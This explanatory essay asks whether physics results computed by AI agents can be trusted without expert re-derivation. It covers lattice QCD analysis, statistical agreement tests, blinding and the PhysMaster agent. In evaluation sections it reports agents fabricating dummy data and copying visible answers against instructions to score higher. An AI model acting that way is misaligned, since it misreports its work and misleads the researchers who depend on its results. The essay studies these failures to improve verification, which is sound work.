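# Whether physics results computed by AI agents can be trusted without expert re-derivation

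## How physics results are computed and how experts check them

Many results in modern physics come from long computer calculations, such as the inner structure of a proton, the rate at which a collider should produce some particle, or the temperature at which a simulated liquid separates in two. Until recently, a specialist wrote the code, chose the fits and judged whether the answer made sense. Since 2025, research groups have given parts of that work, and sometimes nearly all of it, to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the output and continues with little or no human input. The groups often report that their agent's numbers are consistent with expert analyses.

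It is an open question whether anyone should rely on physics results computed by AI agents without expert re-derivation. In a re-derivation, a specialist independently obtains the result again from the inputs, using separate reasoning or code. People would like to skip this step because it is slow and expensive. The main reason not to skip it is the risk of silent errors, which are mistakes that don't stop the program and leave the output looking plausible. For example, a wrong factor of two in the middle of a long calculation can go unnoticed for years.

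### From a grid to a number: lattice QCD

Several of the best-documented agents work in lattice QCD. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks and gluons into hadrons such as protons and pions. At low energies the force is too strong for the usual method of adding up ever smaller corrections. Briceño (2025), in *Introduction to Lattice Field Theory*, notes that physicists still have no systematically improvable pen-and-paper method for calculating hadron masses from the theory.

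The lattice method replaces continuous space and time with a finite four-dimensional grid. Quarks sit on the grid points and the gluon field sits on the links between them. A mathematical step called Wick rotation then swaps ordinary time for imaginary time. After that step each possible arrangement of the fields carries a weight $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the action, a number that the theory assigns to the arrangement. These weights behave like probabilities, so a computer can draw samples from them. Each sample $U_n$ is a field configuration. Groups store sets of configurations and reuse them, and the estimate of any quantity $O$ is its average over the stored set:

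$$\langle O\rangle \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} O[U_n]$$

What a group usually measures on the configurations is a correlator. Roughly, it creates something with the properties of the wanted particle at time zero, removes it at time $t$, and records how strongly the two events are linked. The correlator is a sum of decaying exponentials:

$$C(t)=\sum_n |A_n|^2\, e^{-E_n t}$$

The lowest energy, $E_0$, belongs to the ground state, which is the particle of interest. The higher energies belong to excited states, whose terms decay faster. So in principle one can read off $E_0$ once $(E_1-E_0)\,t$ is much larger than 1.

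In many correlators the signal shrinks exponentially relative to the noise, so the data are worst at the late times where the ground state is cleanest. *Application of Laplace filters to the analysis of lattice time correlators* (2025) adds that statistical tests for further excited states are hard to trust, because they depend on a measure of fit quality that strong correlations between time points tend to make unreliable. For protons and neutrons, *The Spectrum and Scale Setting on 2+1-flavor NME Lattices* (2026) reports that the flat late-time stretch is too short at current statistics, and its fits keep two, three or four states instead.

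That fit is most of the work of computing a particle's mass, but computing its internal structure takes longer. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LaMET-Agent*, describe the whole calculation for parton distributions, which describe how the momentum of a fast-moving hadron divides among its quarks. These distributions are defined using points separated along a light ray, which a grid in imaginary time cannot represent. Large-momentum effective theory (LaMET) gets around this problem. The group measures a correlation between two points a distance $z$ apart, inside a hadron with large momentum $P_z$, and then converts the result in five steps.

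1. Fit the ground state. The analyst combines the correlator above with a second kind, in which an operator probes the hadron partway through its life, and isolates the ground-state part, $h(z,P_z)$. The time window, the number of excited states and the decision whether to average over competing fits all need judgement.
2. Renormalise. The raw $h$ contains factors that blow up as the grid gets finer. The simplest remedy is to divide by the same quantity for a hadron at rest, $h(z,0)$, so that the common factor cancels. At large $z$ that denominator becomes unreliable, so "hybrid" schemes switch to an explicit subtraction beyond some distance $z_s$. The division is arithmetic. The scheme, the value of $z_s$ and the fit behind the subtraction are choices.
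3. Fourier transform from distance $z$ to momentum fraction $x$. The transform is also arithmetic, but it needs values of $h$ out to infinity and the data stop well short of that. Cutting the integral off where the data end can produce false wiggles, so the analyst attaches a tail, typically a decaying exponential multiplied by oscillating terms. The tail is an ansatz: a functional form assumed in advance, whose parameters the analyst then fits.
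4. Match to the continuum theory. This step folds the result with a known function, the matching kernel, and is mechanical once someone has picked the kernel. The kernel does have to belong to the scheme of step 2. Scheme, sign, phase and normalisation are all conventions, meaning choices that must stay the same throughout a calculation, and a mismatch here can easily give a smooth, believable, wrong curve.
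5. Extrapolate. The analyst repeats everything at several grid spacings $a$, momenta and pion masses, then fits a form such as $q(x)+c_a a^2+c_P/P_z^2+\dots$ and keeps $q(x)$. Somebody has to decide which terms go in.

The analyst reruns the chain with other reasonable choices to see how much the result changes, and takes the spread as a systematic uncertainty. This is the part of an error bar that comes from method and assumptions and does not shrink with more data.

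Experts disagree about the tail in step 3, and they argued about it in print in 2025. *Inverse problem in the LaMET framework* (2025) held that current data cover too short a range to determine the curve, and warned against rigid parametric tails. *Large-Momentum Effective Theory's Asymptotic Extrapolation vs the Inverse Problem* (2025) defended the standard method, replying that theory constrains the tail well enough to bound the error and that the proposed alternative would probably inflate error bars without good reason. *Comment on "LaMET's Asymptotic Extrapolation vs. Inverse Problem"* (2025) answered for the critics, pointing to published data where changing the tail model moved the central value as well as the uncertainty. An agent whose result matches an expert's at this step may therefore agree with only one side of this dispute.

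### What an agent changes

In ordinary analysis software, a person makes each of these choices once and the program repeats them exactly. An agent makes some or all of the choices itself, and in most designs it also writes the code. LaMET-Agent is an exception because it leaves the arithmetic to fixed routines. When an agent writes the code, both its choices and its arithmetic can be wrong, and both can vary between runs.

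In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had agents write the code for a search for Higgs bosons decaying to two photons, using public data from the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word, to zero, but the outputs still varied from run to run, partly because other sampling settings stayed at their defaults.

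The study ran 219 trials of each of three stages with one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent succeeded in 58% of trials at preparing the data, 88% at separating signal from background and 74% at sorting events into categories. That model is now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the kinds of failure are more useful. Of the 175 failures, 28 were "semantic" errors, where the agent misread the task and wrote code that ran but gave a wrong answer. In another 23, the agent made up dummy data. A second language model sorted the failures, so these counts are approximate. A check that looked only for crashes would have missed the semantic errors. The study caught them because it had reference solutions and required an exact match.

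### The checks physicists already had

That exact-match rule is a regression test, which runs new code and trusted code on identical inputs and compares the outputs number by number. It is about the strictest check available, but it requires trusted code that does the same calculation, which doesn't exist when the calculation is really new.

A closure test doesn't require trusted code. The group runs its analysis on artificial data with a known answer and checks whether the analysis recovers that answer. A lattice group might build a fake correlator with a ground-state energy of 0.5, add realistic noise, and check that the fit returns 0.5 within its error bar. But if whoever made the fake data shares the analyst's wrong assumption, the test passes anyway.

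People look for bugs while a result looks odd and stop once it looks right, which biases results towards what they expected. To prevent this, a group blinds its analysis by hiding the final result, or the data that determine it, until it has finalized the method. For example, a colleague adds a secret offset to every measured mass and reveals it only after the analysts have committed to their fit.

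Another check is a second independent analysis, in which two teams compute the same quantity with separate code and compare results. For example, each team might count the collisions that pass the same selection. This is the routine practice closest to expert re-derivation, and how much it proves depends on what the two teams share. Finally, large collaborations use internal review, in which colleagues who did not do the work question it before the paper is released. A typical request is to repeat the fit without the first two time points.

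### A silent error among experts

Human specialists make silent errors too. *The war over supercooled water* (Physics Today, 2018) recounts how one such error kept two leading groups at odds from 2011 to 2018 over water cooled far below its freezing point.

Liquid water behaves strangely when it is very cold; for example, its compressibility rises steeply. In the early 1990s theorists proposed that deeply supercooled water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. Real water freezes almost instantly under those conditions, so researchers turned to computer simulation. The decisive calculation gives the liquid's free energy at each density. Each dip, or basin, in that curve is a phase, so two liquids should give two basins. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two basins, but David Limmer and David Chandler at Berkeley found only one. Both groups had used the same model of the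 water molecule, ST2, and should have got the same curve.

They started sensibly, by swapping configurations of molecules and evaluating each other's. Limmer and Chandler (2013), in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models*, reported that both groups got the same energies and the same degree of crystalline order. Average density and compressibility also agreed at the two conditions they tried. Limmer and Chandler concluded that a coding error did not seem to be the cause. This was in effect a regression test, and it passed. But a swapped configuration only tests how a program evaluates a given arrangement of molecules. It cannot test how the program gets from one arrangement to the next, and that was where the mistake lay. (The agreement on density and compressibility is harder to explain, since both depend on that step.)

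Limmer and Chandler also had a physical explanation for the disagreement. In their simulations, density settled about a hundred times faster than crystalline order did. A run that stopped too early would therefore contain partly formed ice, which could be mistaken for a second liquid. They modelled this effect and got free-energy surfaces that looked like the Princeton group's. The explanation was plausible, and Chandler's reputation helped it gain acceptance.

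The Princeton group responded with longer runs and more methods. Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014) found two liquids with six different sampling techniques. The next year, Smallenburg and Sciortino loosened the bonds in ST2 until ice was less stable than either liquid, and still found both liquids. By then the evidence against the Berkeley result was strong, but nobody outside Berkeley could say what was wrong with it.

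Jeremy Palmer, who had joined the Princeton group to speed up its code, publicly suggested in 2013 that the Berkeley program had a bug. Princeton asked for the program later that year but did not get it. Limmer told *Physics Today* that he had been willing to share it but lacked the time and staff to make it usable. In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were freely available on request. The Princeton group promptly requested them, also appealed to the journal's editors, and finally received a working version. Palmer found three or four suspicious places in the code in about a week, and testing them took a few months.

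The Berkeley program used a method called hybrid Monte Carlo. It gives the molecules random velocities, follows their motion for a short time, and then accepts the new arrangement with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-(\Delta K+\Delta U)/k_BT}\right)$$

where $\Delta K$ and $\Delta U$ are the changes in kinetic and potential energy, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The rule assumes that the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the natural spread of velocities at temperature $T$. Limmer and Chandler's paper described the velocities as Boltzmann distributed. The code, however, generated them by picking pairs of molecules and swapping the velocities of their atoms, and it failed to allow for the fact that ST2 molecules are rigid.

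Palmer, Poole and colleagues report in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water* that, at a target temperature of 300 K, the molecules started each move travelling as if at about 597 K and rotating as if at about 3 K. A rigid molecule has three ways to travel and three to rotate, so the two temperatures averaged to 300 K and the total kinetic energy was correct. Checking only that total would not have revealed the error, but the simulated water behaved as if it were tens of degrees too hot, well above the point where the two liquids merge into one. Palmer and his co-authors also trace Berkeley's physical explanation, which had seemed to support the result, to the same bug. Density seemed to settle so much faster than crystalline order because the molecules were travelling too fast and turning too slowly.

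In *Comment on "The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition"* (2018), Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues in the Princeton group changed only the velocities. The original program reproduced Berkeley's single basin, and the corrected one gave two. A conference abstract from the same year, *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models*, reports that three standard consistency checks from statistical mechanics easily detect the fault, and that the corrected program agrees with two independent codes.

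Limmer did not concede. He argued that, in principle, starting velocities need not be chosen in one particular way. That is true, but *Notes on the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues, 2017) shows that a different velocity distribution requires a different acceptance rule, and the Berkeley program had kept the standard one. For the simple case of a single particle on a spring, the paper proves that the standard rule works only with Maxwell–Boltzmann velocities. Limmer's written reply did not pass peer review. Chandler had died in 2017, and other groups have since backed Princeton's free-energy calculations. Whether real water has two liquid forms is a separate question that a model like ST2 cannot settle.

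Palmer complained afterwards that nobody could have reconstructed the Berkeley algorithm from the published paper. A specialist who followed the paper's description would have drawn the velocities correctly, found two basins, and been unable to tell why Berkeley found only one. Princeton had been in roughly that position for five years when it received the Berkeley code.

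## What agreement with an expert result can and cannot show

Developers usually support an agent's numbers by reporting that they are consistent with an expert's. "Consistent" can refer to at least three claims of very different strength. How much any of them proves also depends on whether the agent could see the expert's answer first.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

The strictest claim is that the agent's program passes a regression test. In *LQCDMaster*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write programs for 70 lattice measurements and compared each with an expert's program on identical data. In 63 cases the outputs differed by no more than about $10^{-12}$, which is rounding error. A wrong sign or a missing factor of two would be obvious. The comparison came after the agent had finished checking and rewriting its code, so the agent apparently worked without seeing the expert's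 numbers.

A looser standard is agreement within statistical error, the part of an error bar that comes from having a finite sample. The same paper uses this standard for a new observable, a meson correlation measured along a diagonal path through the grid, which had no published value for the agent to look up. The group ran the agent's program and an independently written one on the same field configurations, and the results agreed within statistical error. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because statistical error describes how much the answer would change with fresh configurations, and both programs used the same ones. If both made exactly the same measurement, their results should have agreed to rounding error, as the 63 did.

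The weakest claim is agreement within total errors, including systematic errors. *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD* (Tan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement within uncertainties with an earlier calculation. The agent reused that calculation's data and had its results in its knowledge base. LaMET-Agent was also compared with published calculations (He and colleagues). The agents used for a Higgs measurement in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) could consult published papers or the internet. In all three cases, the reference result was public.

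An agent that can see the answer may match it without doing the calculation. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers with the key values masked. When the testers left the values in, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them, against instructions. Masking doesn't remove what a model remembers from training, so the testers also took away the tools for running code and made the models guess. They measured memorisation rates below 9%, though they caution that this is not a strict upper limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which is about research on the inner workings of language models, adds that informed guessing can look like reproduction when there are few plausible answers.

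One way to test whether a model is recalling a known answer is to alter the data so that the correct answer changes. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) did this with a famous economics data set whose accepted answer is $1,794, disguising the data and shifting the true effect by various amounts. If the model had been recalling the accepted answer, its estimates would have stayed near $1,794. They instead moved by about $0.80 for each dollar of shift, so the model was using the data, though that alone doesn't make its estimates accurate.

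### Measuring agreement with the pull

Suppose the agent gets $a$ with error $\sigma_a$ and the expert gets $b$ with error $\sigma_b$. If both analyses are right, the difference $a-b$ is zero on average. If they are also independent, their variances add, and the pull is

$$\text{pull}=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

A common rule is to accept any pull between −2 and 2. Two correct, independent results pass this test about 95% of the time.

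Results from the same data are not independent. The lecture slides *Systematic Errors (2) Working with Systematic Errors* model this by giving both results a common random part. Here that means $a=\text{truth}+z+y_a$ and $b=\text{truth}+z+y_b$, where $z$ is the shared fluctuation, with variance $S^2$, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ are separate. The total variance $\sigma_a^2$ is then $S^2$ plus the variance of $y_a$, and likewise for $b$. Subtracting one result from the other removes $z$ altogether, so the variance of the difference is $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2S^2$. With the correlation defined as $\rho=S^2/(\sigma_a\sigma_b)$, this becomes

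$$\sigma_\Delta^2=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

If two results each have an error of 1 and differ by 1, the formula for independent results gives a pull of $1/\sqrt{2}\approx0.7$, which looks like excellent agreement. But if the analyses share most of their data and their errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.95$, the variance of the difference is $\sigma_\Delta^2=2-1.9=0.1$ and the pull is about 3.2. Something is then probably wrong with at least one of the analyses.

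In *Systematic Errors*, Barlow warns particle physicists that when they analyse the same data in two ways, a difference that is small compared with the statistical error isn't good enough, because the results should agree much more closely than that. When one analysis averages all the data and the other averages a subset, Barlow shows that the errors subtract in quadrature, so $\sigma_\Delta^2=\sigma_{\text{subset}}^2-\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$. If the full data give 10 ± 3 and a subset gives 18 ± 5, the difference is 8 with an error of 4, which is a pull of 2. The formula for independent results would have given a pull of 1.4.

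Often nobody knows $\rho$. Barlow gives limits for that case too, based on the smallest error $\sigma_0$ that any method could achieve with the data:

$$\left|\sqrt{\sigma_a^2-\sigma_0^2}-\sqrt{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_0^2}\right|\;\le\;\sigma_\Delta\;\le\;\sqrt{\sigma_a^2-\sigma_0^2}+\sqrt{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_0^2}$$

Suppose the expert's error is 5.0, the agent's is 5.2 and the best possible is 4.8. Then $\sigma_\Delta$ lies between 0.6 and 3.4, whereas the formula for independent results gives 7.2. With that formula, a difference of 7 would have a pull just under 1, but its real pull would be above 2. In lattice work, the analyst can usually estimate $\sigma_\Delta$ more directly by drawing random resamples of the stored configurations, running both analyses on each one, and measuring how much the difference varies.

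Sharing data makes the comparison a more sensitive test of the steps that the two analyses did separately. But any error in the shared part, such as a bad calibration or a faulty set of configurations, cancels along with $z$, so the comparison can't reveal it.

### How little a pass is worth

Even with the right formula, the usual test, which accepts a pull between −2 and 2, often misses moderate errors. If a mistake shifts the agent's result by one combined standard deviation, $\sigma_\Delta$, the pull scatters around 1 instead of 0 and still passes in 84% of cases, compared with 95% for a correct analysis.

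The table below extends this to larger mistakes. The last column is calculated from even starting odds that the analysis is correct, with a mistake of the size shown as the only alternative.

| Shift from the mistake, in units of $\sigma_\Delta$ | Chance of passing | Chance the analysis is correct, given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 3 | 16% | 86% |
| 4 | 2% | 98% |

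If the possible mistake is one standard deviation, passing the test raises the probability that the result is correct from 50% to only 53%. Passing is strong evidence against a mistake of four standard deviations. The correlation matters so much in practice because it changes how many standard deviations a given mistake amounts to. In the example with $\rho=0.95$, a mistake of 1.4 is one standard deviation under the formula for independent results, but about 4.5 under the correct formula. A test using the correct formula would detect the mistake more than 99% of the time.

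### Agreeing while wrong

The table assumes honest error bars, a single mistake and a single comparison. When any of those fails, a pass is worth even less.

A result with wide error bars agrees with almost anything. If the expert has 5 ± 1 and the agent has 10 ± 8, the pull is 0.6, but the agent's result would also have agreed with 0 ± 1 or 20 ± 1. Checks that look diligent can make error bars too wide. Barlow caricatures an analyst who alters the selection cuts by arbitrary amounts, adds the resulting changes in quadrature and calls the total a "conservative" systematic error. A hundred harmless variations that each move the result by 0.2 statistical errors would add a systematic error twice the size of the statistical one. An agent can run a hundred variations overnight, so it could easily inflate the systematic error even more.

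So far, agents seem to understate their uncertainties more often than they overstate them. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on collider analyses where the testers knew the true answers. Among sessions that reached at least a tenth of the expert's score, understatement was far more common. An understated uncertainty makes the pull larger, so a comparison has some chance of exposing it.

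Some mistakes cancel in a ratio, such as the one used to renormalise in LaMET. Say the true values are 0.6 for the moving hadron and 0.8 for the hadron at rest, so the ratio is 0.75. A program that doubles both gets 1.2 and 1.6, and the ratio is still 0.75. The error can go unnoticed until someone uses the numerator on its own. A mistake that depends on the distance $z$ can be harder to spot. It cancels up to the switching distance $z_s$, but beyond that the hybrid scheme fixes the denominator at its $z_s$ value, so the mistake reappears only at large distances, where the data are noisiest.

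Separate mistakes can also offset each other. Suppose a detector records 100 events, of which 20 are background, and it catches 80% of the real ones. The true number of real events is $(100-20)/0.8=100$. An agent that forgets to correct for both background and efficiency also gets 100. If a second data set has 100 recorded events, of which 40 are background, the right answer is 75, but the same calculation still gives 100.

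The last problem is that revision may stop once the result matches the known answer. Suppose each wrong attempt has an independent 30% chance of landing in the range that counts as agreement. If the agent or its supervisor keeps revising until the result agrees, the chance of a false match within five wrong attempts is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. This can happen without anyone cheating, since every revision might fix a real bug. But a reader who sees only the fifth attempt will compute its pull as if it were the first.

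*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes a similar problem in economics, using the example of an analyst who works with an AI assistant to estimate the effect of a medical-insurance rule. Excluding emergency scans gives a 7% reduction with a p-value of 0.03, and restricting the sample to continuously enrolled members gives a 9% reduction with a p-value of 0.01. The reported p-value does not account for the selection among analyses. The paper adds that such work leaves no auditable record by default, so the earlier attempts can disappear.

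### Drift towards published values

Physicists have long known that they themselves may stop looking for errors once a result matches the one they expect. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of experimenter's bias in their field. Their classic example is four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940, which agreed with each other but were all about 17 km/s away from the true value. A later review of those experiments suggested that an investigator keeps looking for errors until the result is close to the accepted one, and then stops.

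Klein and Roodman also collected past measurements of four quantities: the lifetimes of the neutron and of a type of kaon, the mass of the Λ particle, and a ratio that governs neutron decay. They asked whether the measurements were closer to the average published at the time or to the modern value. To compare them, they used $\chi^2$, the sum of the squared pulls, which should roughly equal the number of independent data points. It was 131 for 83 points around the earlier averages and 250 for about 82 around the modern values, so the measurements were closer to the values accepted at the time. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and their own selection biased, and they note that shared techniques with the same unnoticed fault would produce the same pattern.

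The evidence from cosmology is mixed. Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, looked at 28 measurements of the density of dark energy published since 2003, the year of the first results from the WMAP satellite. Only 2 lay more than one standard deviation from WMAP's later value, where about 9 should have. If the measurements were independent, the chance of so few would be about 0.2%. Croft and Dailey suspect confirmation bias, but some of the agreement might come from shared data, since any measurement that included WMAP's data would be correlated with its result. More broadly, *Not Normal* (2016) finds that physics measurements are more likely to agree when they are published close together in time, a pattern that doesn't appear in its medical data.

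Faerber and López-Corredoira (2020), in *A Chi-Squared Analysis of the Measurements of Two Cosmological Parameters Over Time*, found that 163 values of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe expands, disagreed far more than their stated errors allowed. The $\chi^2$ was at least 480, and they concluded that at least a fifth of the measurements had understated errors. Results may still have drifted toward agreement within groups. Croft and Dailey describe about twenty years in which most values clustered near either 50 or 100 km/s/Mpc, while the value they take as correct is about 70. A new result during that period could have agreed well with either group and still been wrong.

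The KTeV experiment blinded its measurement of a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, so that the analysts could not tell whether a correction was moving the result towards the expected answer. The measurement aimed for a precision of $1$–$2\times10^{-4}$. The fitting program added a hidden random constant, typically around $60\times10^{-4}$, and could also flip the sign of the result. The analysts could still test everything else. They removed the sign flip early to finish estimating the systematic errors, and revealed the result one week before announcing it.

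Klein and Roodman describe a version of blind analysis that would suit a comparison between an agent and an expert. Two groups begin with different hidden offsets in their results, so neither can steer towards the other. Later they switch to a common offset, which lets them study their disagreement while the actual value stays hidden. Blinding can delay some cross-checks, and some versions can hide an unexpected signal. It also guards against only this one bias, not against other errors such as a wrong formula.

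Agents need stricter blinding than people do, because a model can remember a published paper even when the paper is hidden from it. In a test by Novák and colleagues, agents write an analysis program using one simulated data set, and the testers then freeze the program and run it on many others with different injected true values. A program that reports the familiar Higgs mass of 125 GeV is therefore wrong on data simulated with a mass of 115 GeV. In a simplified calculation, a program that always reports 125 GeV scores better than the expert analysis on a single data set with the standard mass, because its answer never fluctuates, but it scores far worse over ten data sets. On the real Higgs task, a submission that reported a memorised value scored less than 1% of what the expert analysis did.

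### What agreement does establish

Agreement is good evidence against large mistakes. If the expert gets 1.00 ± 0.05 and the agent gets 1.02 ± 0.05, a factor-of-two error that no other error cancels is very unlikely, because it would normally put the results about nine standard deviations apart. A match to twelve digits on the same inputs is much stronger evidence, since luck cannot explain it. It shows that both programs do the same calculation on those inputs, but they may still share a wrong convention or differ on untested inputs.

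Agreement is also much stronger evidence when many separate quantities match at once. The wrong analysis described earlier, with a 30% chance of landing in range on each attempt, has an 83% chance of matching one quantity within five attempts. Its chance of matching five independent quantities on the first attempt is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. Offsetting mistakes are also less likely to go unnoticed, because they would have to cancel in every quantity.

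Small mistakes that push every result the same way also become visible if someone combines the comparisons. Averaging $N$ independent differences shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ but leaves the common shift unchanged. With ten comparisons, a shift of one standard deviation in each becomes a shift of 3.2 standard deviations of the average, and the chance of passing drops from 84% to about 12%. Novák and colleagues account for this in their score by adding a penalty for any bias that all the simulated data sets share.

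The quantities have to be separate. Twenty points along a parton distribution come from the same few fits and the same assumed tail, so agreement at all twenty may amount to only two or three independent tests. Independent pulls should scatter with a width of about 1. If they all lie close to zero, the error bars may be too wide or someone may have steered the results. Klein and Roodman mention an average of B-meson lifetimes with a $\chi^2$ of 4.5 where 13 was expected. A value that low would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

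Agreement among several agents needs the same caution. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on errors in data collected from scientific papers, points out that random mistakes get outvoted, but a shared misreading of a convention can become the majority answer. Statistics alone then cannot distinguish the misreading from the truth, and checking it requires physics or a record of where each number came from. Five runs of one model could easily share such a misreading.

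Success in one run does not guarantee success in the next. When Novák and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same Higgs task three times with the same instructions, its scores ranged from 8% to 89% of the expert's. A developer who publishes one matching result has tested only the program that produced it, and other runs of the same agent may do much worse.

Novák and colleagues rank three standards for checking a result, from weakest to strongest: a published value, a hidden reference and an injected truth. Matching a published value does not reliably show whether an agent did a sound analysis or recalled the answer. A hidden reference guards against recall, but a single fixed answer cannot distinguish a faulty method from an unlucky fluctuation. The reference is also only as reliable as the expert who produced it. An agent that had matched Limmer and Chandler's water simulation in 2013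 would have agreed with experts but been wrong about the number of liquid phases.

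## PhysMaster and the Collins–Soper kernel

PhysMaster is an agent for theoretical and computational physics from a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *PhysMaster* (Dai, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as an autonomous physicist. Tan, Miao and colleagues then used it to extract the Collins–Soper kernel from lattice data, the calculation mentioned earlier. Their result agreed with an expert calculation within errors and had smaller errors than that calculation at large distances, but both findings are weaker evidence than they look.

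### What the kernel describes

The parton distributions described earlier cover only how quarks share a hadron's forward momentum. Transverse-momentum-dependent (TMD) distributions also cover sideways motion. Theorists usually replace the sideways momentum with a transverse distance $b_\perp$, which a Fourier transform relates to it. A TMD distribution $f$ changes with the energy at which an experiment probes it, and the Collins–Soper kernel $K$ gives the rate of change:

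$$K(b_\perp,\mu)=2\zeta\,\frac{d}{d\zeta}\ln f$$

Here $\zeta$ is a scale that grows as the square of the hadron's momentum, and $\mu$ is the renormalisation scale, 2 GeV in this analysis. Doubling the momentum multiplies $f$ by $2^K$, so if $K=-0.5$, $f$ falls to about 71% of its previous value. Physicists need $K$ to combine measurements from experiments at different energies.

Perturbation theory, which adds ever smaller corrections, gives $K$ accurately at short distances. It fails at larger distances, where fits to experimental data depend heavily on the formula the analyst assumes. Vladimirov (2026), in *Collins-Soper kernel at large b from Chiral Perturbation Theory*, calls this a "rather disastrous situation", in which analyses of TMD distributions agree at small distances but give very different curves at large ones.

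Lattice QCD can reach the larger distances, but the signal falls exponentially as $b_\perp$ grows while the noise stays about the same. The expert calculation, *Lattice QCD Determination of the Collins–Soper Kernel in the Continuum* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025), used five sets of field configurations, with three grid spacings, pion masses down to the physical value and pion momenta up to 3 GeV. It obtained the kernel up to about 1 fm, roughly the size of a proton. Jin-Xin Tan is the first author of both this paper and the one that reanalysed its data with PhysMaster.

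### How PhysMaster searches

PhysMaster divides its work among several language-model agents. A clarifier turns the user's request into a structured task, with constraints and a list of subtasks. For the kernel, the subtasks were fitting the correlators, renormalising, extrapolating and extracting the kernel. Other agents search the literature and build a library of general principles, formulas, parameter values and numerical results for the task. PhysMaster also keeps a collection of methods that worked on earlier tasks and another of facts that people selected from textbooks and trusted papers.

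A theoretician agent does the derivations and writes and runs the code. A supervisor agent assigns the subtasks, evaluates the output using the library, writes a critique and gives a numerical reward. The rewards guide a Monte Carlo tree search, in which each node is an attempt at part of the problem and its branches are follow-up attempts. The search favours the node with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=\bar r+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{n}}$$

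Here $\bar r$ is the node's average reward, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $M$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $C$ controls how strongly the search favours rarely visited nodes. Suppose the parent has ten visits and $C=0.5$. A node with eight visits and an average reward of 0.8 scores 1.07, while a node with two visits and an average of 0.6 scores 1.14, so the search tries the second node next. In the long run, most of the effort goes to attempts that the supervisor rates highly. If the supervisor's judgement is wrong, that effort can lead to a wrong answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor can hallucinate when it evaluates new ideas.

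### From correlators to the kernel

The analysis starts from correlators that Tan, Gong and colleagues had already computed. These correlators describe a fast pion whose quark and antiquark are a distance $z$ apart along the direction of motion and $b_\perp$ apart across it. The two are joined by a staple-shaped path of gluon links that runs a distance $L$ beyond the pair, crosses over and comes back.

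PhysMaster first divides each correlator by the one with the quark and antiquark at the same point:

$$R(t)=\frac{C_{z,b_\perp}(t)}{C_{0,0}(t)}$$

The pion's exponential decay in time cancels in the ratio, which levels off once the excited-state contributions become negligible. The plateau's height is the bare matrix element, $\Phi_{\text{bare}}$. The agent chooses the time window and whether to fit a flat line or include an excited state. Tan, Gong and colleagues compared both fits and kept the one with an excited state because its error estimate was more conservative.

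The next step is renormalisation:

$$\tilde\Phi^R=\frac{\Phi_{\text{bare}}}{Z_O\sqrt{Z_E(2L+|z|,\,b_\perp)}}$$

The path of links contributes a divergence that grows with its length. $Z_E$ is the average of a Wilson loop, a closed rectangular path made of two such staples. Dividing by the square root of $Z_E$ therefore removes the divergence of one staple. $Z_O$ is a constant that removes a remaining, milder divergence.

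The data become very noisy at large $\lambda=zP^z$, where $P^z$ is the pion's momentum. PhysMaster replaces them with an assumed tail:

$$\tilde\Phi_{\text{tail}}(\lambda)=e^{-\lambda/\lambda_0}\left[c_1(-i\lambda)^{-n_1}+c_2\,(i\lambda)^{-n_2}\,e^{i\lambda}\right]$$

It fits the five parameters to the data at fairly large $\lambda$, with priors, which are expectations about their values that someone sets in advance. A Fourier transform then converts the distance to a momentum fraction $x$. The result, $\tilde f$, still depends on $b_\perp$ and $P^z$:

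$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int\tilde\Phi(\lambda)\,e^{i(x-1/2)\lambda}\,d\lambda$$

The kernel comes from comparing $\tilde f$ at two momenta, $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$K=\frac{1}{\ln(P_1/P_2)}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{H(P_2)\,\tilde f(P_1)}{H(P_1)\,\tilde f(P_2)}\right]$$

$H$ is a matching factor from perturbation theory. Dividing by the logarithm in front magnifies errors. For momenta in the ratio 6 to 4, the logarithm is only 0.405, so a 5% error in the ratio of the two $\tilde f$ values changes $K$ by about 0.12.

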